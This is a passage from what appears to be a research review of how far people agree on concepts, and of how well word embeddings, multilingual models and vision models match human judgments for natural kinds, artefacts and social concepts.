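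Participants were also poor judges of how much others agreed with them. They typically guessed that about two-thirds of people would give the same answer, even when almost nobody else did. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above about 80 per cent. Researchers presumably have the same bias, so their sense that everyone understands a concept in the same way is a poor substitute for measuring agreement.

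In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 adjectives, such as whether a finch is smart. The gap narrowed, with 6 to 11 versions of each animal concept and 6 to 16 of each politician concept. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most also agreed that Trump is rich, but they split over whether he is interesting. In these examples, people disagree about the evaluative adjectives in both domains. But they may disagree about what "graceful" means rather than about what seals are like.

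Politicians are also an extreme comparison. They are individuals, and two people can agree on what a senator is while disagreeing about whether Joe Biden is more like Barack Obama or Richard Nixon. Party loyalty probably widens such disagreements. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary social concepts, such as judge or aunt.

### Abstract words and the brain

Many social and evaluative concepts are more abstract than animals, so research on abstract words offers indirect evidence. In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, Wang and Bi (2021) had 20 adults rate how 90 words relate in meaning, and recorded the brain activity each word evoked. The words were Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect", and included some social and emotional concepts (Concepticon, *Concept list Wang 2021 90*). The more abstract a word was,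 the more people differed in both their ratings and their brain activity.

A larger set of brain recordings suggests the opposite. For *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) scanned people while they rated the familiarity of 806 nouns, in three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 participants. They measured how consistent the pattern of activity for each noun was across people. Consistency fell as concreteness rose, with correlations of −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the default mode network, a set of regions involved in memory and in thinking about other people. The relationship remained after controlling for how common a word is and how early people learn it.

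Mazurchuk and colleagues argue that abstract words draw on social and emotional experience, just as concrete words draw on sight, sound and touch. If so, a word like "aunt" could have as firm a basis in shared experience as "heron". But they measured consistency only in the brain, so their results don't refute Wang and Bi's finding about ratings. Ratings are also closer to what researchers compare with models.

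Disagreement about abstract words may also have little to do with lasting differences between people. In *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, Botch and Finn (2024) analysed brain scans of 45 people who each listened to four stories. Each person's response to the concreteness of the words was similar across stories and distinctive enough to help identify that person. Responses to abstractness varied within the same person as well as between people. Two people may differ over "relationship" because its meaning shifts with the context for both of them. Training a model on one person's answers could in principle teach it that person's version of a concept if that version is stable, but it wouldn't help if the answers keep changing.

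The most direct brain evidence on social meaning comes from *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant, 2025). Twenty-four people listened to the same stories in a scanner. For each person, the researchers fitted a model that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the meanings of the words, and used it to estimate which concepts each point responds to. They then measured how far each person's estimates were from those of the rest of the group. People differed most in regions that represent social information, and the researchers suggest this is because those regions combine what people perceive with their own beliefs and experiences. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that a person's own pattern explained over 30 per cent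 of the variance in that person but less than 2 per cent in others.

The implications for behaviour are less clear. *Open reviews* (2025) notes that many readers will ask about the missing link to behaviour. Two people's brains might respond differently to "aunt" even though both people would group aunts with cousins. It also raises the possibility that some of the variation comes from differences in how well the model predicts each person, and suggests repeating the analysis with a cruder model, such as one based on speech sounds, to see whether the same regions still stand out.

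### Comparing 125 people's definitions

Durstewitz and Buehler compared natural, artefactual and social concepts in a single experiment. They chose three concepts from each domain, at three levels of generality, and asked 125 people to define all nine in their own words by completing sentences such as "A plant is..." in 100 to 150 characters. They excluded 13 definitions that were unusable or off-topic. They also corrected the spelling and removed the opening words, so that the shared concept name would not make the definitions look alike.

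A neural network called a sentence encoder then turned each definition into a vector of 768 numbers. For each concept, the dissimilarity of the definitions by participants i and j was:

d_ij = (1 − cos(v_i, v_j)) / 2

This is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for opposite ones. Durstewitz and Buehler split each dissimilarity into four parts:

d_ij = α + a_i + a_j + e_ij

Here α is the dissimilarity to expect between two random people, a_i and a_j are how much further than usual each person's definition is from everyone else's, and e_ij is whatever remains. They define sharedness as:

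S = 1 − α

If the average cosine between people's definitions is 0.6, the average dissimilarity is 0.2 and sharedness is 0.8. The table gives the nine sharedness values, which have 95 per cent confidence intervals of between ±0.009 and ±0.014.

| Domain | General | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | plant 0.787 | flower 0.814 | rose 0.846 |
| Artefact | clothing 0.809 | jacket 0.847 | blazer 0.833 |
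| Social | game 0.789 | board game 0.815 | chess 0.822 |

The values look close together partly because even unrelated definitions score well above zero. The average cosine between a definition of a rose and one of a jacket was 0.330, or 0.665 on the sharedness scale. Between a rose and a flower, it was 0.596, or 0.798 on the sharedness scale. People's definitions of "plant" were therefore slightly less similar to one another than definitions of "rose" were to definitions of "flower".

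People did not agree more about the natural concepts overall. Average agreement was 0.816 for natural concepts, 0.830 for artefacts and 0.809 for social concepts. Agreement varied more with generality, rising from 0.795 for general concepts to 0.825 for intermediate ones and 0.834 for specific ones. It was almost the same for plant and game, and for flower and board game. The natural concept scored clearly higher than the social one only at the specific level, with 0.846 for rose and 0.822 for chess.

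Earlier research had suggested that people would agree most about concepts at the intermediate, or basic, level, such as "apple" rather than "fruit" or "Granny Smith". Jacket followed that pattern, but rose and chess, which had the highest values in their domains, did not.

Durstewitz and Buehler also calculated idiosyncrasy, the share of the variation in dissimilarity that comes from some people's definitions being further than others' from everyone else's:

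I = 2τ² / (2τ² + σ²)

In this formula, τ² is the variance of the personal terms a_i, and σ² is the variance of the remainder. The values ranged from 0.646 for game to 0.725 for jacket, which the researchers take as support for the view that people have stable personal versions of concepts. But each person defined each concept only once, and that definition enters every comparison involving that person. An oddly worded sentence would therefore raise the score as much as an unusual concept would. Asking the same people for a second definition some weeks later would help to tell the two apart.

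### How much weight the missing advantage can bear

Each cell of the table has only one concept, so we can't separate the effect of a domain from the peculiarities of a word. Durstewitz and Buehler call the findings illustrative. The social concepts are also an unusual selection, because all three are games. A game has explicit rules that people can cite in a definition, and chess has a board and pieces that are easy to picture. Some games are barely social, such as a Sudoku solved alone, which participants saw as an example in another part of the study. People might disagree much more about a judge's authority or the fairness of a decision.

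The result also depends on how general the chosen words are. Researchers who study folk biology expect people to agree most about generic species, such as oak and robin. "Rose" is probably at that level, while "plant" names a whole kingdom. If "rose" fairly represents living kinds, and "jacket" and "board game" represent the basic level for artefacts and social concepts, the agreement values are 0.846, 0.847 and 0.815 respectively. People then agree more about the living kind than about the social concept, but no more than about the artefact. This comparison shows how easily the choice of level can change the result, but it was made after the fact and uses only one word per domain, so it doesn't rescue the prediction.

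Defining a concept is also a different task from judging similarity. On Boster's account, redundant features help people sort birds alike, but the same redundancy could lower agreement in definitions. One person may write that a plant has leaves, another that it grows in soil and a third that it makes food from sunlight, and the three would still sort plants from animals in the same way. Low sharedness for "plant" is therefore compatible with high agreement in a sorting task. Artefacts usually have an obvious function to mention, and most people who define a jacket will probably say that it goes over other clothes.

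A further difficulty is that the measuring instrument is itself a neural network. Durstewitz and Buehler warn that an encoder may make finer distinctions in domains that its training text covers more fully. If that text covers plants better than board games, the encoder could separate two definitions of "plant" while treating equally different definitions of "board game" as nearly the same. People would then appear to agree more about board games than they do. Two other encoders ranked the nine concepts in much the same order (Kendall rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.72), so a quirk of one encoder is an unlikely explanation. But encoders learn mostly from English and Western web text, so they could all share the same bias. Using such a measure to set a human ceiling for neural networks would be partly circular.

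The vectors also carry little information about individuals. Participants chose which of two descriptions, such as a rose with dark red petals and one with white petals, better fitted their idea of the concept. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description whose vector was closer to that of the person's own definition. These predictions were right 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent when the researchers used another participant's definition and 50 per cent for guessing. People repeated their own choices 89.3 per cent of the time. Vectors that capture so little of what is particular to each person could easily miss a modest difference between domains.

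The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Four-fifths were not native speakers of English, although all reported an advanced level, and 60 per cent were students. People who learned "blazer" in a classroom may define it more uniformly than people who grew up with the word, and Medin and Atran worried about students' knowledge of plants. The results are still evidence against a large advantage in agreement for every natural kind when people describe things. They don't show whether people agree more about living kinds when judging similarity, and they provide little evidence about roles, institutions or values.

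### Emotions, evaluations and expertise

People may disagree about an item because it is a borderline case or because they hold different concepts. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes with cartoon faces. They asked 253 people to adjust one feature at a time, such as the curve of the mouth, and passed each face from person to person until it looked happy, sad or ambiguous. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions.

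When people judged whether faces showed positive or negative emotions, they disagreed more about ambiguous faces than clear ones. But when they rated how happy a face was, they disagreed more about clearly happy faces than ambiguous ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale. Removing borderline cases from a test of emotional concepts would therefore not remove the disagreement.

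People seem to differ at least as much when they evaluate one another. *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025) attributes most of the meaningful variation in complex judgments, such as how trustworthy someone looks, to factors specific to the person judging. If that holds for evaluative concepts generally, a model with one fixed set of answers could match only the smaller part of these judgments that people share.

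People can disagree about natural kinds too. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* describes how chemists and laypeople conceive of water differently. The ceiling could therefore be low for a natural kind if the sample mixes experts with novices, and high for a social concept if the people sampled have similar training.

### What ceilings to expect in each domain

Marti and colleagues' figures put rough bounds on m, the share of people who hold the most common version of a concept. The chance that two random people hold the same version lies between m² and m. For the most widely shared animal, that chance was 70 per cent, so at least 70 per cent of people hold its most common version. For the most widely shared politician, it was 33 per cent, so at most about 57 per cent do (the square root of 0.33 is about 0.57). A model that learned the most common version would therefore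 have the same concept as a clear majority of people for that animal, but would match little more than half of people, at best, for any of the politicians.

But the limit for the least shared animal is 37 per cent, about the same as for the least shared politician. These limits are also shares of people rather than of answers. People with different versions of a concept still give many of the same answers, so the limits for individual questions should be higher and closer together, which fits the lack of a significant difference in raw agreement.

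The evidence suggests that the ceiling is lower for politically charged and evaluative concepts than for the most familiar animals. It gives no good reason to expect a lower ceiling for artefacts than for living kinds, and the ceiling for ordinary roles and relations, such as judge and aunt, is largely unknown. Researchers who compare a model's scores across domains therefore need to measure the ceiling for each set of items, with the same task and the same kind of participants. Asking each person the same questions twice would also help. If people repeat their own answers 88 per cent of the time but agree with one another much less, a model that adapts to the individual could score above the ceiling for a model that gives everyone the same answers.

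## Do word meanings match across languages more for natural kinds?

Comparing neural networks trained on different languages is another way to test the folk-biology prediction. Researchers train one network on English text and another on Danish text, then check whether words that are translations of each other have similar relations to other words. If natural divisions in the world shape concepts, these relations should match most for words like "dog" and least for words like "judge". The test doesn't compare networks with people directly, but each network learns from what one community of speakers has written, so the comparison also gives some evidence about how those communities use words.

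### How to compare two languages

The networks in these studies produce word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In the common skip-gram method, a network learns to predict which words appear near a given word, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The dimensions of two separately trained embeddings don't correspond, so researchers can't directly compare the vector for "dog" with the vector for *hund*, its Danish translation. Instead, they measure how similar words are to each other within each language and compare those similarities across languages, as in representational similarity analysis (RSA).

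Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, did this for 1,010 concepts in 41 languages from ten language families. They took the words from NorthEuraLex, a database that gives the word for each concept in many languages, mainly of northern Eurasia. The embeddings came from each language's Wikipedia. For "Tuesday" in English and Danish, the procedure is:

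1. Find the 100 words on the list that are most similar to "Tuesday" in the English embedding, such as "Thursday", "Monday" and "evening".
2. Translate them into Danish and measure how similar each translation is to *tirsdag* (Tuesday) in the Danish embedding.
3. Correlate the 100 English similarities with the 100 Danish ones.
4. Repeat the process in the other direction, starting from the 100 words most similar to *tirsdag*.
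5. Average the two correlations to get the alignment of "Tuesday" between English and Danish.

Averaging over pairs of languages gives a score for each concept, and averaging over concepts gives a score for each of 21 domains, such as animals or kinship.

"Tuesday" aligns well, but "beautiful" does not align well with the French *beau*. The closest English neighbours of "beautiful" are "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51), while the French translations of these words have similarities to *beau* of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The closest neighbours of *beau* include the words for brother, father and uncle, probably because French uses *beau* to form words for in-laws, such as *beau-père* (father-in-law). A low score can therefore result from how a language forms its words, even if English and French speakers have much the same idea of beauty.

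Thompson and colleagues checked their scores against bilingual people's ratings of how similar translated words are in meaning. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. When they averaged the Dutch–English pairs within each of 15 domains, the correlation rose to 0.60. The scores for single words are therefore noisy, and the domain averages deserve more weight.

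### Aunts, dogs and branches

Number words, words for time such as "day" and "week", and common kinship terms such as "daughter" and "aunt" aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. Natural kinds and things found in nature varied widely. "Wind" scored 0.38, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28, but "feather" and "branch" scored only 0.12. "Food" scored 0.42 and "sad" 0.32. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and English speakers' ratings of concreteness (p = 0.33).

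These scores seem less low when compared with how well English matches itself. When the researchers aligned two English embeddings trained on different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53, so "dog" scored about 70 per cent as high across languages as the average word did within English. But scores within English ranged from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty". If number words score higher within English than animal words do, part of their lead across languages comes from how reliably an embedding captures them. A fair comparison would measure each domain against its own English–English score.

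The table shows where some of the 21 domains ranked, with 1 for the best aligned.

| Rank | Domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | Quantity |
| 2 | Time |
| 3 | Kinship |
| 5 | Animals |
| 7 | The physical world |
| 9 | Food and drink |
| 14 | Social and political relations |
| 15 | Emotions and values |
| 16 | Clothing and grooming |
| 17 | Agriculture and vegetation |
| 21 | The house |

Animals rank well above social and political relations and above emotions and values, as the folk-biology prediction implies. But artefacts, which should be in the middle, are near the bottom. This agrees with Malt's finding that languages divide up household containers differently. Kinship, a social domain, ranks above animals, and plants rank far below animals. The result for plants is hard to interpret because their domain also covers farming. "Branch" is also a poor test of words for living kinds, since it names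 a part of a tree rather than a kind of tree, and in English it can mean a bank's local office.

The middle of the ranking also depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages* (2018), covered about 1,000 meanings in 55 languages. Thompson and colleagues found each word's 40 nearest neighbours in both languages and kept only the neighbours that appeared on both lists, which removes some of the disagreement before the comparison starts. Quantity, time and kinship again ranked highest, but food was near the bottom, whereas it was ninth in 2020. In the 2018 abstract, they list animals among the domains that vary substantially, along with politics, food and emotions, but in the discussion they describe the alignment of animal words as intermediate. They also had domain labels for only about 600 of the meanings in 2018 and assigned the rest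 using a statistical model with about 70 per cent accuracy. The order of the middle domains is therefore weak evidence for or against the prediction.

Animal words may vary partly because people write about what they do with animals. In the 2020 study, animal words aligned better between societies with similar cultures (r = 0.26), and the correlation was 0.29 when the researchers measured only how similarly the societies obtain food. The relationship with culture was much weaker for emotion words. An embedding for "sheep" depends on whether people write about wool, sacrifice or food, and may contain little about what a sheep looks like. The people who sorted Boster's bird specimens could see the features that occur together because of evolution, but a network that learns only from text must rely on what writers mention.

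### Why do kinship words match so well?

Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores of kinship, time and number words to their internal structure. Words for close relatives differ along a few dimensions, such as sex and generation. "Mother" differs from "father" in sex and from "grandmother" in generation, and the same is true of their translations. Number words have an even more rigid structure. Counting in tens is a cultural invention, but once two languages have adopted it, "five" relates to "ten" in English almost exactly as *cinco* relates to *diez* in Spanish. Danish provides a small test of this explanation, because some of its number words preserve an older system of counting in twenties. *Tres* (60), for example, comes from "three twenties". These irregular words align slightly less well with other languages than regular Danish number words do.

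This explanation and Boster's both describe situations in which it hardly matters which features a learner attends to. In Boster's explanation, people agree about birds because birds have many correlated features, so different features lead to similar groups. With close relatives, there are few features to choose from. Judges and priests differ in many ways that aren't correlated, so the choice of features matters more. That may be why words for social and political relations align much less well than kinship terms, even though both domains are social.

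Part of the high score may also come from how the measure works. Suppose that 20 of a kinship word's 100 neighbours are other words for relatives, with an average similarity of 0.8, and that the other 80 have an average similarity of 0.3. Suppose also that the similarities within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are uncorrelated between two languages. The variance between the groups is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04 and the variance within them is 0.01, so the correlation between the languages is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, even though they share only the separation between words for relatives and other words. A domain whose words form a small, tight cluster can therefore score highly even if the languages don't match on finer distinctions. The scores alone don't show how much of the kinship result comes from this and how much from shared dimensions such as sex and generation.

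The test also starts from words that dictionaries treat as translations, so it misses cases where one language has a word for a category and another doesn't. In Awajún, *uma* means a sibling of the opposite sex, and English has no single word for that. NorthEuraLex concentrates on northern Eurasia and doesn't cover Awajún, but the same problem arises wherever languages group relatives differently. Words for "aunt" can also align well when languages disagree about which relatives count as aunts, as long as people write about aunts in similar ways. The kinship result is therefore good evidence that social words don't always align poorly, but weaker evidence that societies share the same kinship concepts.

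### Do concrete words align better after all?

By contrast, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that languages agree more on how words relate in meaning when the words are more concrete. They sorted words into ten bands, from the most abstract to the most concrete, and sampled 1,000 words from each. They translated the words with Google Translate and trained a separate embedding on Wikipedia in each of 35 languages. Within each band, they measured the distance between every pair of words and correlated these distances between languages. The correlation between a band's concreteness and its average agreement was 0.82 across the ten bands.

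Translation errors could produce such a trend, since a program probably mistranslates "injustice" more often than "spoon". Lewis and colleagues therefore ran a second test that needed no translation. They took 38,500 essays written in English by native speakers of 35 languages for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and trained a separate embedding on the essays from each native language. Agreement again rose with concreteness (correlation 0.78). The two correlations show that agreement rises fairly regularly, but they don't measure the size of the rise, because even small increases from band to band can give a high correlation.

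Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with Thompson and colleagues, one of which is the choice of words. They show in their supplement that the words in the earlier study cluster around certain topics and come mostly from the concrete end of the scale. This could plausibly explain why that study missed a trend, just as it would be hard to find a relationship between height and weight among people of about the same height. But Lewis and colleagues go too far when they say in the supplement that Thompson and colleagues inferred that abstract concepts are more coherent in general, because the earlier study reported no significant relationship in either direction.

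The other explanation is that the earlier study compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues included distant words too. Separate evidence shows that this choice affects the scores. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared NorthEuraLex words in 53 languages. Average agreement was 0.33 when they described each word by its similarity to its 100 nearest neighbours, and 0.42 when they used the whole vocabulary (on a scale that slightly stretches ordinary correlations). But these averages cover all the words, so they don't show whether including distant words raises agreement more for concrete words than for abstract ones.

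Correlations might be higher for concrete words simply because they tend to be higher for sets that mix several categories. A band of very concrete words is likely to contain animals, tools and foods, which are easy to separate in almost any embedding. If abstract words form fewer obvious groups, the trend would partly reflect how varied each band is.

Lewis and colleagues also repeated the earlier analysis and reported a "small negative relationship between concreteness and semantic alignment", which grew stronger with their larger set of words. Read literally, this means that concrete words aligned worse, the opposite of their main result. They may have meant that concreteness reduces differences between languages, so it is unclear what the repeated analysis found.

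Lewis and colleagues also tested whether concrete words simply appear in more consistent contexts, whatever the writer's native language. In 35 collections of essays that each mixed all the native languages, concreteness no longer predicted agreement (r = 0.02). This result is less informative than it seems, because the average correlations between the mixed collections were above 0.98 in every band, which left almost no room for a trend.

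The choice of words probably explains much of the conflict, but measuring how much would require testing the same words with both methods. Even that test would not show whether natural kinds align best, because being concrete is different from being a natural kind. "Hammer" and "aunt", for example, refer to things people can see, but neither names a natural kind. Still, concreteness could make animals appear to align better than institutions and virtues. It may do the same in comparisons between models and people, since *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that concreteness drove the agreement on a set of 40 words.

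The two groups' results are more similar on the importance of local structure. Lewis and colleagues grouped words by meaning and found that relations within a group vary less across languages than relations between groups. For example, two languages may have similar relations among food words but differ in how closely they connect food with religion.

### What newer multilingual models add

*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages using two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. The study divided the concepts into four domains and used RSA to compare the relations within each domain across languages. In both models, "socio-cultural" words had the highest agreement and "nature and motion" words had the lowest. After adjusting for how distantly related the languages are and how far apart their speakers live, the average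 correlations between languages in mBERT were about 0.13 for socio-cultural words and 0.08 for nature and motion words. In XLM-R-large, they were about 0.08 and 0.02.

This apparent reversal of the folk-biology prediction doesn't come from a direct comparison of living kinds with social roles or institutions, because the domains don't match those categories. The socio-cultural domain includes colours, actions and artefacts, as well as numerals and words for time, which also did best in the earlier studies. Kinship terms are in the "biological core" domain, with body parts and pronouns. "Nature and motion" combines animals and plants with verbs of movement, and Thompson and colleagues had already found that verbs align poorly. The contrast remained when Wang and colleagues moved some concepts between domains, but they didn't move kinship terms. The correlations are also so low that the models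 may be poor guides to what these words mean when they appear without a sentence.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, used more informative categories. The study examined a version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. Because the model puts all its languages in one space, Mathewson could directly measure the cosine similarity between a word's vector and the vectors of its translations. The averages, after a correction that removes directions common to most of the vectors, were:

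| Category | Average similarity across languages |
|---|---|
| People | 0.77 |
| Nature | 0.72 |
| Animals | 0.60 |
| Properties | 0.57 |
| Body parts | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.54 |
| Pronouns | 0.45 |

Words for people again scored higher than words for animals, but these are basic words such as "man" and "woman", not words for professions or institutions. Scores for animals also varied widely. "Louse" had the lowest score of any concept, 0.12, which Mathewson attributes to its rarity in modern text. "Fly" has two meanings in English, which lowers its score. When Mathewson examined a smaller set of 39 languages without the correction, "dog", "fish" and "bird" scored at least 0.95, compared with an average of 0.80 for all the words. Words for common animals thus seem to align very well in this model, and the lower animal average may be due more to rare and ambiguous words than to animals as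 a kind.

Neither study shows that independent learners converge, because a network that learns many languages uses the same parameters for all of them, and developers train a translation model specifically to connect sentences with the same meaning. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing modern language models that each learned a single language. The researchers found that rotating one model's internal vectors could recover those of another, and that alignment exceeded shuffled controls for every pair of models. This supports the idea that separate learners can arrive at similar structures, but the result concerns the models' representations as a whole, so it is not evidence about natural kinds in particular.

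People may agree across languages far more than embeddings suggest. Fu and colleagues asked 253 speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, to rate how strongly 207 basic concepts relate to 13 dimensions, such as colour, smell, emotion and social life. A pattern shared by all participants accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in their ratings, while differences between languages accounted for only 4 per cent. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because almost anyone would relate "red" to colour more than to smell. Still, low alignment between embeddings is poor evidence that speakers of different languages have different concepts. Wang and colleagues predict that people's judgments will also agree more across languages for socio-cultural words than for words about nature and motion, but they tested only models.

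## Which objects do vision models group as people do?

The folk-biology prediction is that models should match people better on animals and plants than on artefacts such as cars and chairs. Photographs of objects allow a direct test, because researchers have compared many vision models with people's similarity judgments for both living things and artefacts. The results for animals mostly fit the prediction. But in the clearest comparison by category, a model matched people almost as well on cars as on animals, and less well on fruit and vegetables than on either.

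### Pictures from a single category

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) made that comparison in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. They collected six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated how similar two pictures from the same set were, from 0 (not similar at all) to 10 (very similar). Each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 across the six sets.

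The models were mainly image classifiers, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to name the main object in a picture. One classifier, VGG, matched people best in all six sets. The table gives the share of the variation in people's average ratings that VGG's similarities explained, the reliability of the ratings, and the first figure divided by the second. This division is the correction for unreliable human data described earlier, applied to a squared correlation.

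| Set | Variation explained | Human reliability | Explained ÷ reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Animals and automobiles come out nearly level. Fruits and vegetables are well behind both, and furniture is last.

The ratios are rough, because Peterson and colleagues don't explain how they computed reliability. Their reliabilities are probably too low, since a model shouldn't be able to explain more than the reliable part of the variation. After an adjustment described below, VGG explained 0.67 of the variation for furniture, where the reliability is 0.65, and 0.72 for the mixed set, where it is 0.70. The reliabilities might, for example, be correlations between two halves of the raters. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula raises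 them to between 0.73 and 0.95, and the ratios become 0.61 for animals, 0.56 for automobiles, 0.37 for fruits, 0.35 for vegetables and 0.24 for furniture. The order of the categories is the same with or without this correction.

People's ratings were much more reliable for animals (0.90) than for fruit (0.57). Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between pairs rather than noise. Real differences contributed nine times as much variation as noise for animals, but only 1.3 times as much for fruit. People may disagree more about fruit, or the pictures of fruit may have differed less. A set of animals that includes both primates and sea creatures has some very unlike pairs, while most pieces of fruit may be about equally alike. If that is the reason, the animals were an easier set for VGG as well as for people.

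Fruits and vegetables are also an odd test of living kinds, because they are parts of plants and people may group them by how they are eaten, as Atran's example of the avocado suggests. A set of trees or wild flowers would be closer to what researchers of folk biology study.

### What a classifier knows but gives little weight

Peterson and colleagues wanted to find out whether VGG lacked the information people use or only gave it little weight. They weighted each of the 4,096 numbers in its representation separately, choosing the weights that best predicted people's ratings. They then tested the weights on ratings not used in the fitting. The easier test used new pairings of photographs from the fitting, and the stricter test used new photographs.

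| Set | Original | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

For furniture, the variation explained is high on the easier test but falls by almost half when the photographs are new, apparently because the weights had adapted to particular pictures of furniture. For animals, it falls only from 0.84 to 0.74.

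Dividing the stricter figures by the reliabilities gives 0.82 for animals, 0.70 for automobiles, 0.63 for fruits, 0.56 for vegetables and 0.54 for furniture. Animals now score clearly higher than automobiles, which is this study's best support for the folk-biology prediction. Furniture now scores almost as high as vegetables, so its very low original score was partly due to the weights.

Weights fitted to one category worked poorly for another. Those fitted to animals explained only 2 per cent of the variation for furniture, and those fitted to fruits explained 14 per cent for animals, compared with 58 per cent without fitting. This may be because people attend to different features in different categories, as they did for songbirds and other birds in Boster and D'Andrade's study. If so, a network with one fixed set of weights will match people better in some categories than in others, even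 if it has equally good information about all of them.

Even for animals, VGG's original representation lacked the taxonomic groups that matter most to folk biology. A tree built from people's ratings had clear groups that made taxonomic sense. VGG's similarities explained more than half of the variation in those ratings, but a tree built from them had no such groups. Reweighting the representation restored most of this structure.

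A second experiment confirmed that the restored structure was meaningful to people. Peterson and colleagues used a computer to divide 120 new photographs in each set into two, three or four clusters, based on either the original or the reweighted similarities. Participants then had to learn by trial and error which cluster each picture belonged to. They learned the clusters more easily when these were based on the reweighted similarities. In one division of the animals, the original similarities had grouped primates with four-legged animals and small land animals with sea animals, but the reweighted similarities separated both pairs.

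### Telling one kind of object from another

The ratings above compare animals with animals and chairs with chairs, whereas most THINGS triplets mix different kinds of thing, because each was drawn at random from a collection of 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million odd-one-out answers that 5,301 people had given about photographs of these objects. Some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, have an obvious answer, while others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, are ambiguous.

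To find out which concepts the models shared with people, the researchers used a statistical model of the human answers called VICE. It scores every object on 45 dimensions, such as how strongly it relates to animals, food or vehicles. These scores predict about 64 per cent of people's answers, close to the human ceiling of 67.2 per cent. The procedure for scoring a vision model was then:

1. Keep only the triplets for which VICE predicts the human answer correctly.
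2. For each triplet, take the two objects that people kept together and add up their scores on each dimension.
3. Assign the triplet to the dimension with the highest total, so that the cat, the dog and the candelabra would probably count towards animals.
4. Calculate the vision model's odd-one-out accuracy separately for each dimension.

A perfect model could score 100 per cent on these triplets, which removes much of the problem that people may agree less in some domains than in others. However, the triplets leave out the answers that 45 dimensions can't explain.

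The models represented food and animals well, and objects related to sport or royalty poorly. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which fruits and vegetables did badly, because the two tasks measure different things. If a tenth of the objects were animals, a random triplet would contain exactly two animals 2.7 per cent of the time and three animals 0.1 per cent of the time. A high score for animals therefore mostly means that a model groups two animals together when the third object is something else. It doesn't show that the model agrees with people about which animals are most alike. Similarly, a model may easily separate food from tools and still disagree with people about whether a pear is more like an apple or a lemon.

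High accuracy on food is also only weak evidence about natural kinds, because food includes things people make, such as bread, as well as fruit and vegetables.

### The order changes with the model

The concepts a model represents well depend on its training data. The study included classifiers trained on ImageNet, as well as image–text models such as CLIP, which are trained to match pictures with captions. It also included ViT-G/14, a very large classifier trained on about three billion labelled pictures.

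On one of the animal dimensions, the ImageNet models did worst and the image–text models did well. On vehicles, some ImageNet classifiers did best and the image–text models were among the worst. Relative to vehicles, the image–text models therefore did better on animals than those classifiers did. Whether the results support the folk-biology prediction could depend on which type of model is tested. The best ImageNet model also did better than ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids.

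Much of this variation disappeared after the researchers fitted a linear probe to each model. One version of CLIP matched 46.7 per cent of human answers overall before the probe and 60.6 per cent afterwards, while one of the best ImageNet classifiers rose only from 52.8 to 56.7 per cent. After the probe, ViT-G/14 and the image–text models had the highest accuracy on almost every dimension. The ImageNet models remained ahead on some, including outdoor objects and powdery things.

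The advantage of ViT-G/14 and the image–text models was largest for the royal and sports dimensions, which are about as close as THINGS comes to social concepts. A crown and a throne differ in shape and material but go together because of an institution, and a racket and a pair of trainers go together because of what people do with them. Training a model only to tell a thousand categories apart does little to make it group such objects. Captions could supply the connection, but they can't be the only way to learn it, because ViT-G/14 learned from labels and also did well.

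Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that royal and sports objects are hard to recover because they matter less to people's judgments. The models' representations did generally predict less important dimensions less accurately. But the researchers ranked the 45 dimensions by importance, and the royal one is seventh, ahead of vehicles at tenth. Low importance may help explain the result for sport, which is seventeenth, but it explains the royal result poorly.

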